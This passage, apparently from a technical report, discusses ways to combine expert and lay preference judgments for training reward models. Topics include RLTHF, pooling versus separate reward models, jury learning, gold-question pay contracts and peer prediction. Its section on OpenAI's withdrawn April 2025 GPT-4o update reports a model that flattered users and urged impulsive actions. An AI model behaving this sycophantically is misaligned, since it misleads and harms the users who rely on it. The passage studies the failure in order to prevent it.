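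The table shows what happens if the developer sends every split vote to the expert, assuming a lay judgment costs $1.50 and an expert one costs $30.

| Method | Share that goes to the expert | Accuracy | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 100% | 90% | $30.00 |
| Lay raters at 0.65, then expert | 68% | 89% | $24.98 |
| Lay raters at 0.80, then expert | 48% | 94% | $18.90 |

When lay raters have an accuracy of 0.80, combining their judgments with the expert's is cheaper and more accurate than using the expert alone, because the lay raters are rarely all wrong on the same question. At 0.65, they disagree so often that the developer saves little money.

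The method fails when lay raters share a mistake. If all three choose the same wrong answer on 10% of questions because it is long and confident, their votes will be unanimous and the expert will never see those questions. At least 10% of the final labels will be wrong, however good the expert is. To detect this, the developer should also send the expert a random sample of the questions with unanimous votes.

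An AI model can replace the lay raters in the first round. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a general-purpose language model label all the comparisons and trained a reward model on its labels. They then ranked the comparisons by how much higher the reward model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. A large gap meant that the label fitted a strong pattern in the data and was probably right, while a small or negative gap meant that the pair was hard or that the label was probably wrong.

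The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most doubtful ones to people. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and those it treats as reliable, and repeats the process. On two datasets, one of summaries and the other from Anthropic's work on helpfulness and harmlessness, the method matched the results of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on the fully human-labelled data.

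This is strong evidence that most comparisons don't need a person, at least when the aim is to reproduce ordinary human preferences, but it is weaker evidence about expert knowledge. The language model needs a basic understanding of the task. If it is confidently wrong about a drug, the reward model may learn the same mistake and rank the wrong label among the most reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the confident labels, but fewer than one comparison in a thousand, or at most about nine in a set of 10,000. If 10% of the confident labels were wrong, nine checks would find no error 39% of the time, so a developer with medical questions would want to check many more.

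### Correcting lay judgments with a sample of expert ones

If the developer already has a large set of lay judgments, experts can judge a small part of it, and the developer can use their labels to adjust the rest. Snow and colleagues did this separately for each lay rater. They measured how often the rater said yes when the expert label was yes, and how often when it was no. The logarithm of the ratio of these two rates was the weight of the rater's yes. They weighted a no in the same way.

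A vote's weight then depends on what the rater says. A nervous rater might call 95% of unsafe answers unsafe, but also 50% of safe ones. This rater's "unsafe" vote has a weight of ln(0.95/0.50), or 0.64, about the same as an ordinary lay vote. Their "safe" vote has a weight of ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.30, slightly more than a vote from the expert who is right 90% of the time. In Snow and colleagues' experiments, this correction raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the task about sentences and 3.4 on the one about the order of events.

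Developers can also use a small sample of expert judgments to correct an overall result. Suppose lay raters compare a new model's answers with an old model's on 10,000 medical questions and prefer the new model on 62%. Doctors then judge a random 400 of the same pairs for correctness. On those 400, the lay raters preferred the new model 244 times (61%) and the doctors preferred it 208 times (52%). The lay raters were therefore 9 points too favourable, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 62 − 9 = 53%.

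The precision of this estimate depends on how often the two groups disagree about a pair. Suppose that only the lay raters preferred the new model on 44 of the 400 pairs, and only the doctors did on 8. The corrected 53% then has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the doctors' 400 judgments alone. The developer would need about 760 doctors' judgments to get the same precision without lay raters. If the groups disagreed on 25% of pairs instead of 13%, this simple correction would be no more precise than the doctors' 400 judgments alone. The uncorrected 62% has a margin of only 1 point, but it estimates how often lay raters prefer the new model, not how often doctors do.

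At $30 each, the extra 360 expert judgments would cost $10,800, while the 10,000 lay judgments cost $15,000. Buying the lay judgments just for this estimate would therefore not make sense. The correction is useful when the developer has them anyway, for example to train a reward model.

Training requires correcting individual comparisons, which the developer can also do with the expert sample. Suppose doctors agree with the lay choice 90% of the time when it is the shorter answer and 60% of the time when it is the longer one. The developer can then train the reward model towards a 90% chance that the lay choice is better in the first case and a 60% chance in the second. With 100 expert judgments in each case, the standard errors of these estimates are 3 and 5 percentage points.

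The expert sample has to be random within each group of comparisons. Expert judgments on questions that split the lay raters can't be used for this, because the developer chose those questions for their difficulty, and lay raters are probably more reliable on the rest. Experts' mistakes also pass into the corrected data. The method treats the experts' view as the standard, so it suits questions about doses but not matters of taste.

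## Keeping expert and lay judgments separate in training

When expert and lay judgments both matter, the developer can keep them separate while training the reward model, instead of using one to correct the other. The usual practice is to pool them, training on all the judgments together without using any record of who made them.

### What pooling does

Suppose a developer has 200 expert comparisons and 800 lay comparisons of the same two answers. The experts favour A in 90% of theirs (180 to 20), and the lay raters favour B in 60% of theirs (480 to 320). The pooled votes split 500 to 500, so a reward model trained on them gives both answers the same score. A model trained only on the expert votes would score A higher by 2.20, and one trained only on the lay votes would score B higher by 0.41.

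The tie also depends on how many judgments the developer bought. With 400 expert comparisons instead of 200, A would win 57% of the pool, and with 100 it would win 46%, even if nobody's opinion changed. Since expert judgments cost more than lay ones, their price partly determines how much influence experts have.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, which preferred short, detailed or technical answers. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons matched the raters' choices only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers sorted the comparisons into three clusters and trained a reward model on each, agreement rose to 67.9%. They blame majority dominance for the pooled model's poor result, but the groups were equal in size, so the conflict between their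 preferences may have been enough to cause it. Real groups overlap more than these did, so separating them would probably help less.

### Pooling as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled reward model learns in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the rater is an expert. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

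Borda count of A = the average, over all other answers X, of P(A beats X)

Pooling expert and lay comparisons can make the ranking of two answers depend on whether a third is included. Suppose 60% of comparisons come from lay raters, who all prefer B to A, and 40% from experts, who all prefer A to B. With only these two answers, B gets the higher score. The developer then adds answer C, a copy of A with a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers A to C, the experts prefer C to B, and the lay raters prefer B to C. A beats B 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 70%. B beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 60%. The reward model now ranks A above B, although no rater has changed their mind about those two. A developer who generates several similar answers to a prompt could cause this by accident.

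Comparisons also leave out how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If including the information benefits the 20% who need it by 10 points and leaves everyone else 1 point worse off, the average benefit is 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against including it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

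Pooling expert and lay judgments ranks answers by average benefit when the hidden differences between raters are random noise that affects every answer alike. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when raters differ only through random error, but risky when experts and lay raters differ systematically.

### Ways to keep the groups apart

To keep expert and lay judgments separate, the developer has to record who made each judgment, whether that person is an expert or a layperson, and which question they were answering. Many datasets lack this information. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the public dataset HelpSteer2 originally contained only the average of five raters' scores, and its creators added the individual ratings later.

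| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model for each group or dimension | Prompt and answer | One score from each model |
| One model with the rater as an input | Prompt, answer, and the rater's identity and group | The score that rater would probably give |
| A chosen jury | Prompt, answer and a list of seats | The jury's predicted verdict |
| A predicted spread of opinion | Prompt and answer | A range of likely scores |
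| A mixture of reward models | Prompt and answer | One score blended from several |

The simplest method is to train a separate reward model on each group's judgments. A developer who follows Coyne's advice to split the judgment would train one for each dimension, such as correctness and clarity. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

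| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model rated helpfulness nearly as well as the specialist, but it still ranked the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. With separate scores, a developer could see that such an answer was both helpful and harmful.

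Separate models are not always worth building. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 AI-generated research ideas, then trained a reward model on each person's ratings. When ranking pairs of ideas, the models agreed with their own researcher 77% and 80% of the time. Each agreed with the other researcher about 75% of the time, so training a separate model for each person gained only 2 to 5 percentage points. A model trained on ratings by the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the two researchers only 54% and 46% of the time. A developer can run the same test on experts and lay raters. If a model trained on lay judgments predicts the experts' choices almost as well as one trained on the experts' own judgments, pooling the two sets will do little harm.

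### Raters as inputs and chosen juries

A single model can serve all the groups if it takes the rater as an input. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained one on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. When a model was given only the comment, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding rater characteristics such as gender, race and politics reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. A label of only "expert" or "lay" would probably also leave out much of what predicts a person's ratings, so it is worth recording who each rater is.

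Gordon and colleagues used these predictions to simulate juries. The developer decides what kinds of raters should fill, say, 12 seats. The program draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the results. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median verdict. In the example with answers A and B, a jury of two experts and ten lay raters would cast 5.8 votes for A on average, and one of four experts and eight lay raters would cast 6.8. Allocating seats is a way of setting weights that anyone can read and dispute. Like weights, the allocation can vary with the question.

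The researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and 16 produced usable ones. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters, and using the juries changed 14% of the program's decisions. The jurors' votes are predicted rather than cast by people. Taking the median protects against wrong predictions about a few jurors, but not about most of the experts.

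### Predicting the spread of opinion

If a dataset has no record of who its raters were, the developer can still train a model to predict how widely opinions vary. In one version, each answer gets an average score μ and a spread s, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns them into a probability:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Siththaranjan and colleagues detected hidden context by measuring how much of the variation in predicted scores was explained by differences between answers. The share was 89% in models trained on helpfulness alone and 77% in models trained on harmlessness alone. It was only 53% in models trained on the pooled data, a sign that raters had applied more than one standard.

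The researchers also tried a cautious rule that scores each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, at the 1st percentile. In a version of the model that predicts a probability for each of several score levels, the rule cut the share of jailbreaks where the model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%.

Comparisons alone can't determine the spread, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If answers A and B have average scores of 2 and 1, each with a spread of 1, A has a 76% chance of winning. The chance is the same if the averages are 20 and 10 and the spreads are 10. To solve this, the researchers added two coarse labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. They took these labels from other reward models and AI judges, but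 human raters could provide them.

A single average and spread also describes opposed groups badly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that raters' scores often form clusters or opposite camps. If experts score an answer 2 and lay raters score it 8, a bell curve centred on 5 gives the highest probability to a score neither group chose. Predicting a probability for each score avoids this, but still doesn't show which group holds which view.

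### Mixtures of reward models

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines four scoring components in one reward model. A router weights each component's contribution to the final score according to the behaviour being judged. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots. On six walking tasks, with comparisons from 100 raters, robots trained this way scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for those trained with a single component. The advantage was negligible when the comparisons came from only 10 raters. On a door-opening task where raters largely shared one criterion, the single-component version did better.

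The mixture seems to help when raters judge by varied criteria, but it doesn't separate experts from lay raters. The router's input includes the behaviour but not the rater's identity, so each answer still gets one score. Given the pool of 500 votes for A and 500 for B, it would learn the same tie as an ordinary reward model. A developer who knows which raters are experts would do better to use that information directly.

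### Putting the scores back together

Keeping expert and lay scores separate lets the developer postpone deciding how to weight them. Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so the developer eventually has to combine the scores or choose between them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral about values. Separate scores at least let the developer make the choice openly and change it later without paying for the judgments again.

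A weighted sum with equal weights still gives more influence to the group whose members agree more with each other. In the example with answers A and B, the experts' model puts A ahead by 2.20 and the lay model puts B ahead by 0.41. Adding the scores puts A ahead by 1.79, because the experts agree more and their model therefore learns a larger gap. The answers would tie if the experts' weight were about 16%. The developer should decide deliberately whether agreement within a group should give it more influence. Wang and Peters (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, rescale rewards against each group's own past rewards, which helps to prevent the dominant group from outweighing the rest.

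Alternatively, experts can set a minimum standard, and lay preferences can decide among the answers that meet it. Suppose doctors score three answers about a child's fever for safety, and parents score how much they like them, both out of 10.

| Answer | Doctors | Parents | Equal weights | Doctors weighted 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, names the danger sign | 8 | 4 | 6.00 | 6.80 |
| B: warm, omits the danger sign | 3 | 10 | 6.50 | 5.10 |
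| C: fairly warm, names the danger sign | 6 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.15 |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins with 70% of the weight on the doctors. C wins only if the doctors' weight is between about 54% and 56%. If the doctors instead require a score of at least 6, B is out and C wins because parents prefer it to A. A weighted sum suits qualities that can make up for each other, such as brevity and warmth, but a minimum standard is better when they can't, since warmth doesn't make up for a missing danger sign.

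The developer can't set a minimum standard from comparisons, since the better of two answers may still be dangerous. Doctors have to say which answers are acceptable, much as in Fang and colleagues' coarse labels. The rule also doesn't reward the model for being safer than the minimum, and a small scoring error near the cutoff can let a bad answer through. If every answer fails, the developer needs a fallback, such as ranking them by the doctors' scores.

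Gu and colleagues compromised between the two rules by subtracting penalties from the score for a researcher's taste when an AI judge found faults such as invented claims or an unworkable plan. A high enough taste score can still outweigh a fixed penalty. Before the taste scoring, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording alone would not raise its score, a precaution that might also help with lay judgments. The two PhD researchers preferred the resulting ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 pairs, which could be due to chance.

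The developer can also give different users different answers instead of choosing one for everyone. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters often disagree about length and format, which users could easily set for themselves. It also found disagreement about when a chatbot should refuse a request, which is harder to leave to the user. An answer about the safe dose of paracetamol shouldn't depend on the user's preferences either. A sensible combination is to apply the experts' minimum standard to everyone and let users choose the style.

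### What separation costs

Separate models each have less data to learn from. In the example with answers A and B, the experts' model would learn from 200 comparisons instead of 1,000. One remedy is to train a general reward model first and then continue training a copy on each group's judgments. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports results from this approach for seven countries. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%, but for South Africa it fell from 64.1% to 61.8%.

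Their own method raised the average to 63.4%. It dropped most of the comparisons that the general model already predicted correctly and gave less weight to those that contradicted that model most strongly. For expert judgments, this down-weighting carries the same risk as Cao and colleagues' method, which also discounts raters who contradict the model.

Another remedy is to share one reward model and adjust it slightly for each rater. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how generously each person scores and how widely they spread their scores, then pulls both estimates towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets this weight:

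τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much raters truly vary, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. If τ² is 100, a rater with many judgments and a V of 25 keeps 80% of their own estimate, while a newcomer with a V of 400 keeps 20%. Raj tested this on the scores of 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one adjustment for everybody, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person, and 23.3 when each person's fit was pulled towards the average. The method corrects for how strictly people score but not for differences in taste, since it almost never changes which of two answers the model expects a rater to prefer.

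Keeping the judgments separate also means more maintenance. Two groups and three dimensions can require six reward models, each needing its own test data and fresh judgments as the main model changes. A model labelled "expert" may still average views as incompatible as those of the three psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues studied.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, or too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two points at which favourable signals from users outweighed other signals.

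During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a weighted sum, each new term reduces the relative influence of the old ones, even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI published no weights and also suspected other changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

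Before launch, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were experienced model designers, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had the two groups' judgments separately and knew they conflicted, but it released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

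OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when tests with users look good. A model would then have to meet the hands-on testers' minimum standard, however popular it was with users. The testers also need to be asked about the right problem. OpenAI had not explicitly included sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style.

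## Paying raters by checks against known answers

Weighting expert and lay judgments, or keeping them separate, achieves little if raters answer without reading. A flat fee per comparison gives them a reason to do this. Suppose a firm pays $1.50 per comparison, and a careful judgment takes six minutes but a guess takes one. A careful rater earns $15 an hour, while one who guesses earns $90. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, which compared unpaid and paid crowdworkers on a difficult task, found that financial incentives can make work faster but lower its quality. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but a rater can still spend the hour on something else.

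### A contract with ten checks

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The firm (the principal) offers a contract, and the rater (the agent) then chooses the effort that best balances expected pay against the trouble of earning it. The firm can't see this effort and can only check a few of the rater's answers. It therefore needs a contract that raters will accept and that makes the effort it wants their best choice.

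A common contract adds a bonus to the base pay for passing a test. Suppose the firm mixes ten gold questions, each with two options, into the 100 comparisons and pays a bonus for at least eight correct. A rater who is right with probability p on each gold question gets the bonus with probability:

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

| Rater | Right on each gold question | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
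| Guesser | 50% | 5% |
| Honest lay rater | 65% | 26% |
| Better-informed lay rater | 80% | 68% |
| Expert | 90% | 93% |

If raters value their time at $15 an hour, careful reading costs them an extra $125 over the 100 comparisons. An expert who reads carefully instead of guessing raises the chance of a bonus by 87.5 percentage points, so any bonus above about $143 makes the effort worthwhile. The lay rater at 65% gains only 21 percentage points, so would need a bonus of about $604. With hard gold questions, the contract penalizes raters who are honestly uncertain, and a lay rater who understands the odds may sensibly decide to guess.

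Lowering the pass mark to six would give this lay rater a 75% chance of the bonus, but 38% of guessers would pass too. Using easier gold questions works better. If careful lay raters get 95% of them right, they pass 99% of the time, while guessers still pass only 5% of the time. Such a test measures care, not knowledge, so the firm shouldn't use the scores to decide how much weight to give a rater's medical judgments.

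### Choosing the gold questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a principal-agent model of preference rating to derive two criteria for gold questions. The questions should have near-certain answers, because when careful people split evenly on a question, a thoughtful answer looks the same as a random guess. They should also look like ordinary questions, or raters will save their effort for the checks.

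To find questions with known answers, the researchers suggest choosing the comparisons an existing reward model is most certain about, then having experts filter them. On most of six preference datasets, when the reward model was in its most certain 10% of comparisons, its choice matched the recorded one over 90% of the time.

Ninety raters on Prolific took part in a test of the second criterion. Each chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were checks, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right. For 45 raters, the checks were gold questions, which had known answers but looked like ordinary comparisons, while for the other 45, the same two questions also included an instruction to select a particular response. The table shows accuracy on the remaining seven comparisons.

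| Type of check | Raters who passed | Raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Visible instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of check separated better raters from worse ones. The gold questions seemed to separate them better, but with so few raters and questions, the 4-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because everyone could earn it.

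### Why more checks help slowly

A firm with more gold questions (questions with known answers) can measure its raters more precisely, but raters can adjust their effort to the pass mark. Suppose the firm pays a bonus to raters who get at least 80 of 100 gold questions right. A rater who is right 90% of the time passes 99.9% of the time. If the rater eases off to 87%, the chance of passing falls only to 98%, so there is little reason to keep up the extra effort. To hold raters at 90%, the firm has to move the pass mark closer to 90, and then some raters who made the full effort will miss the bonus through bad luck. Most people dislike this risk and want higher pay to accept it.

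In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues measure this cost as the difference between what the firm could achieve if it saw effort directly and what it achieves with n checks. They prove that with a pass-or-fail bonus the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 10 checks to 100 divides it by about 4.5. If raters could only choose among a few fixed levels of effort, the difference would shrink exponentially. The golden-question paper extends the slower 1/√(n log n) rate to a wider class of tests.

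Paying in proportion to the gold score is better in this respect, because the difference then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Ten times as many checks divide it by ten, and Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can make it shrink faster. If raters don't mind risk, the difference disappears under proportional pay, however few checks there are. Proportional pay is also better for the honest lay rater, who would get about 65% of the maximum bonus instead of a 26% chance of all of it.

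The drawback is that guessers get half the maximum. Raters who go from guessing to 90% accuracy earn only another 40% of the maximum, so it has to be about $313 instead of $143 to cover the expert's extra $125 of time. The firm could recover some of the added cost by lowering the base pay.

### Whose answers count as gold

Someone has to decide which answers are correct, and if pharmacists do, the firm pays lay raters to agree with pharmacists. That is reasonable for questions about doses, where pharmacists are usually right and a lay rater may be able to look up the answer. Paying for agreement also makes sense if the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly for agreement with its researchers, and, as Coyne notes, the researchers also graded the answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts.

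For questions of taste, the same bonus corrupts the data. Suppose the firm wants to know which answers patients find condescending but uses pharmacists' opinions as the gold answers. If a lay rater agrees with the pharmacists on 55% of pairs, answering honestly gives the rater a 10% chance of passing the ten-question test. A rater who can predict the pharmacists' choices 80% of the time can raise that chance to 68% by reporting those predictions instead. Because the ordinary questions look the same as the gold ones, the rater will give predictions there too. The firm would then be paying for lay opinions but getting lay predictions of expert opinions, and the two groups would appear to agree more than they do.

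On questions of taste, a company can still check whether raters are reading carefully by including pairs where the better answer is obvious, such as a coherent answer and one about a different subject. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a method that needs no written gold answers. A company shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives less weight to users who don't tend to prefer the better model's answers. This could help with feedback from ordinary users, whom nobody has vetted. But an attentive user will sometimes have a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer, so the company needs many choices from each user, and people with unusual tastes may look careless.

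Expert gold answers can also be unreliable. The three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied disagreed so much that any one of them might fail a test written by another. A firm can reduce this problem by keeping only questions on which several experts independently agree.

### Raters who spot the checks, and random audits

Raters can sometimes identify gold questions by comparing the questions they received. Suppose a firm has 50 gold questions, gives each rater a random ten and sends every ordinary question to only one rater. Any question that two raters have both seen must then be gold. If 20 raters share their lists, each gold question on one rater's list has a 99% chance of appearing on at least one other. The group can answer those questions carefully and guess the rest. To prevent this, the firm can replace gold questions often or send many ordinary questions to several raters.

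The firm can also have an expert audit a random sample of each rater's finished work. Raters can't spot these checks because the firm chooses them afterwards, and the sample resembles the rest of the work. But audits are expensive. At $30 per expert judgment, ten audits cost $300 per rater, twice what the rater earns for all 100 comparisons. Writing fifty gold questions costs $1,500 at the same rate, or $1.50 per rater if the firm uses them for 1,000 raters. The firm also pays each rater $15 for the time spent answering ten of them.

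Audits also reveal little about care when the two answers are close in quality. In Liu and colleagues' model, if careful raters would pick answer A with probability p and the expert would pick it with probability q, a careful rater agrees with the expert this often:

1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If p and q are both 95%, the careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, while someone flipping a coin agrees 50% of the time. If both are 60%, the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time, and it would take about 2,500 audits for that two-point advantage over coin flipping to be twice its standard error. The researchers point out that a firm able to pay for hundreds of expert checks per rater could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but would then have to find a way to assess the experts.

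In calculations, tying pay to consistency on repeated questions generally gives better results, especially where most pairs are close in quality. *CRACKS* (2024) used a bonus of this kind for crowdworkers who labelled geological faults in 400 images. Workers earned $1 for each batch in which their consistency passed a threshold, up to $20 on top of about $71. When raters compare answers, however, such a bonus gives them a reason to adopt an easy rule, such as always picking the longer one.

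### Experiments with performance pay

Bonuses have improved crowdwork on some tasks but not others. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports four sets of experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with a base payment of $0.50 and a possible bonus of $1.

| Task | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spotting differences between images | More correct answers |
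| Copying out handwriting | No significant effect overall |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No significant effect |

On the two tasks where bonuses worked, people who spent longer did better. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found. On the other two tasks, transcribing handwriting and speech, time and quality had no significant correlation. Most of the handwriting was easy, and workers without a bonus already copied 95% of it correctly. They got only 75% of the words right in the speech task, but apparently couldn't make out the rest however hard they listened. This could plausibly explain why bonuses worked on only some tasks, though four tasks are too few to prove it. Similarly, a lay rater who has never heard of a drug interaction can't catch it by trying harder, unless the firm allows time to look it up.

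Ho and colleagues suggest that employers run a small pilot at a flat rate to see whether people who take longer do better work. A developer could do this separately for each kind of question. If lay raters who take longer judge clarity better but safety no better, a bonus might improve their judgments of clarity, but the developer needs people who know more to judge safety.

The size of the bonus and the threshold for earning it also mattered. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect on proofreading. Workers did better when earning the bonus required finding 75% of the typos that others had found, but not clearly better when it required finding all of them, perhaps because some gave up. Giving everyone the extra dollar unconditionally improved proofreading about as much as the bonus, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. One likely reason the unconditional dollar helped is that workers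 already feared that the employer would reject poor work. When the researchers guaranteed the base pay to anyone who found a single typo, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested almost the same contract as in the ten-question example. They asked 307 people on Prolific to say whether each of 100 building entrances was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. The base pay was £4.50, and some participants could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Those offered the bonus spent 27% longer on each image than the others but were only slightly more accurate (80.1% compared with 78.2%).

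Clear instructions had a much larger effect. Participants with detailed rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for those told only that a wheelchair user should need no help. The bonus made a significant difference only for the group with detailed rules. But the researchers had used those rules to write the answer key. The rules required ramps to have a handrail, so someone with the vague instructions who reasonably judged a ramp without one to be accessible was counted as wrong. Part of the 11-point gap may therefore come from unstated criteria, which a bonus can't fix, rather than from worse judgment.

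### When raters can copy an AI

These experiments took place before raters could easily ask a chatbot for the answer. A rater who copies an AI that is right 98% of the time passes the ten-question test 99.9% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that the cost of preventing such copying grows without limit as the AI improves.

Suppose careful checking takes five minutes of a rater's time, worth $1.25, and catches every mistake the AI makes. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking changes one answer in ten, so a firm that pays per correct answer would have to pay $12.50 for each one to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the firm would have to pay $62.50. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy can avoid this problem.

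Researchers have proposed including some questions where the AI's suggestion is known to be wrong and paying raters a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of questions are like this and the bonus is $25, a rater who checks every question and corrects these errors earns an average bonus of $1.25 per question, however rarely the AI errs on the others. In simulations with survey and protein data, a method that combined these checks with a careful choice of which items to label cost roughly 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise results. The researchers did not test the method on real raters.

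The proposal works best when the firm supplies the AI and can plant errors in its suggestions. The firm can't plant errors when a rater privately consults a chatbot, so it needs questions that experts are sure about and current models get wrong, and it has to keep finding new ones as models improve. Gold questions chosen by a reward model's certainty will tend not to work, because a good chatbot will probably get them right too.

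## Paying raters by comparison with other raters

On matters of taste, or where expert-written gold answers cost too much, a firm can instead score each rater's reports against those of other raters. Economists and computer scientists call this peer prediction. Raters who read the same answers carefully should notice related things, so one careful rater's report helps to predict another's, whereas a guess does not.

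### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two raters $1 each if they give the same answer. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better. Each rater's signal, meaning what they privately perceive before deciding what to report, is right 80% of the time, independently of the other rater's. If both report honestly, they agree 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. A rater who thinks A is better therefore expects 68 cents for saying A and 32 cents for saying B, if the other rater is honest.

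Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can expect to earn more by changing only their own strategy. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, raters base that expectation on their own signals and what those suggest about other raters' signals. But a payment rule can have several equilibria. If both raters always answer "A", they agree every time and earn the full $1, while a rater who switched to honest answers would match the other only half the time. This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports don't depend on the signals, yet the raters earn more than they would by being honest, and with no effort.

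When one answer is much more common than the other, honesty may not be an equilibrium. Suppose raters label single answers as safe or unsafe, 10% are unsafe, and raters are again right 80% of the time. Most answers that look unsafe to a rater are then actually safe. A rater who sees one that looks unsafe should expect an honest second rater to label it unsafe only 38% of the time, and so earns more by saying "safe".

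Expert knowledge creates a similar problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of an expert labeling a picture of an Iberian lynx. If other people will probably just write "lynx", the expert does better to write "lynx" too.

### Scoring the prediction behind a report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved the problem of rare answers by treating each report as a prediction. In the safety example, a rater who sees a danger should think there is a 38% chance that another rater will report one, and a rater who sees none should put the chance at 22%. The firm works out these figures in advance. When a rater reports "unsafe", the firm enters a forecast of 38% for that rater and scores the forecast against another rater's report.

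The score comes from a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn the most by giving their true probability. One such rule, the Brier rule, pays 1 − 2(1 − q)² if the other rater says "unsafe" and 1 − 2q² if the other says "safe", where q is the forecast chance of "unsafe". Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, write the resulting payments as a small table. For this example it would be:

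| Rater's report | Other rater says "unsafe" | Other rater says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
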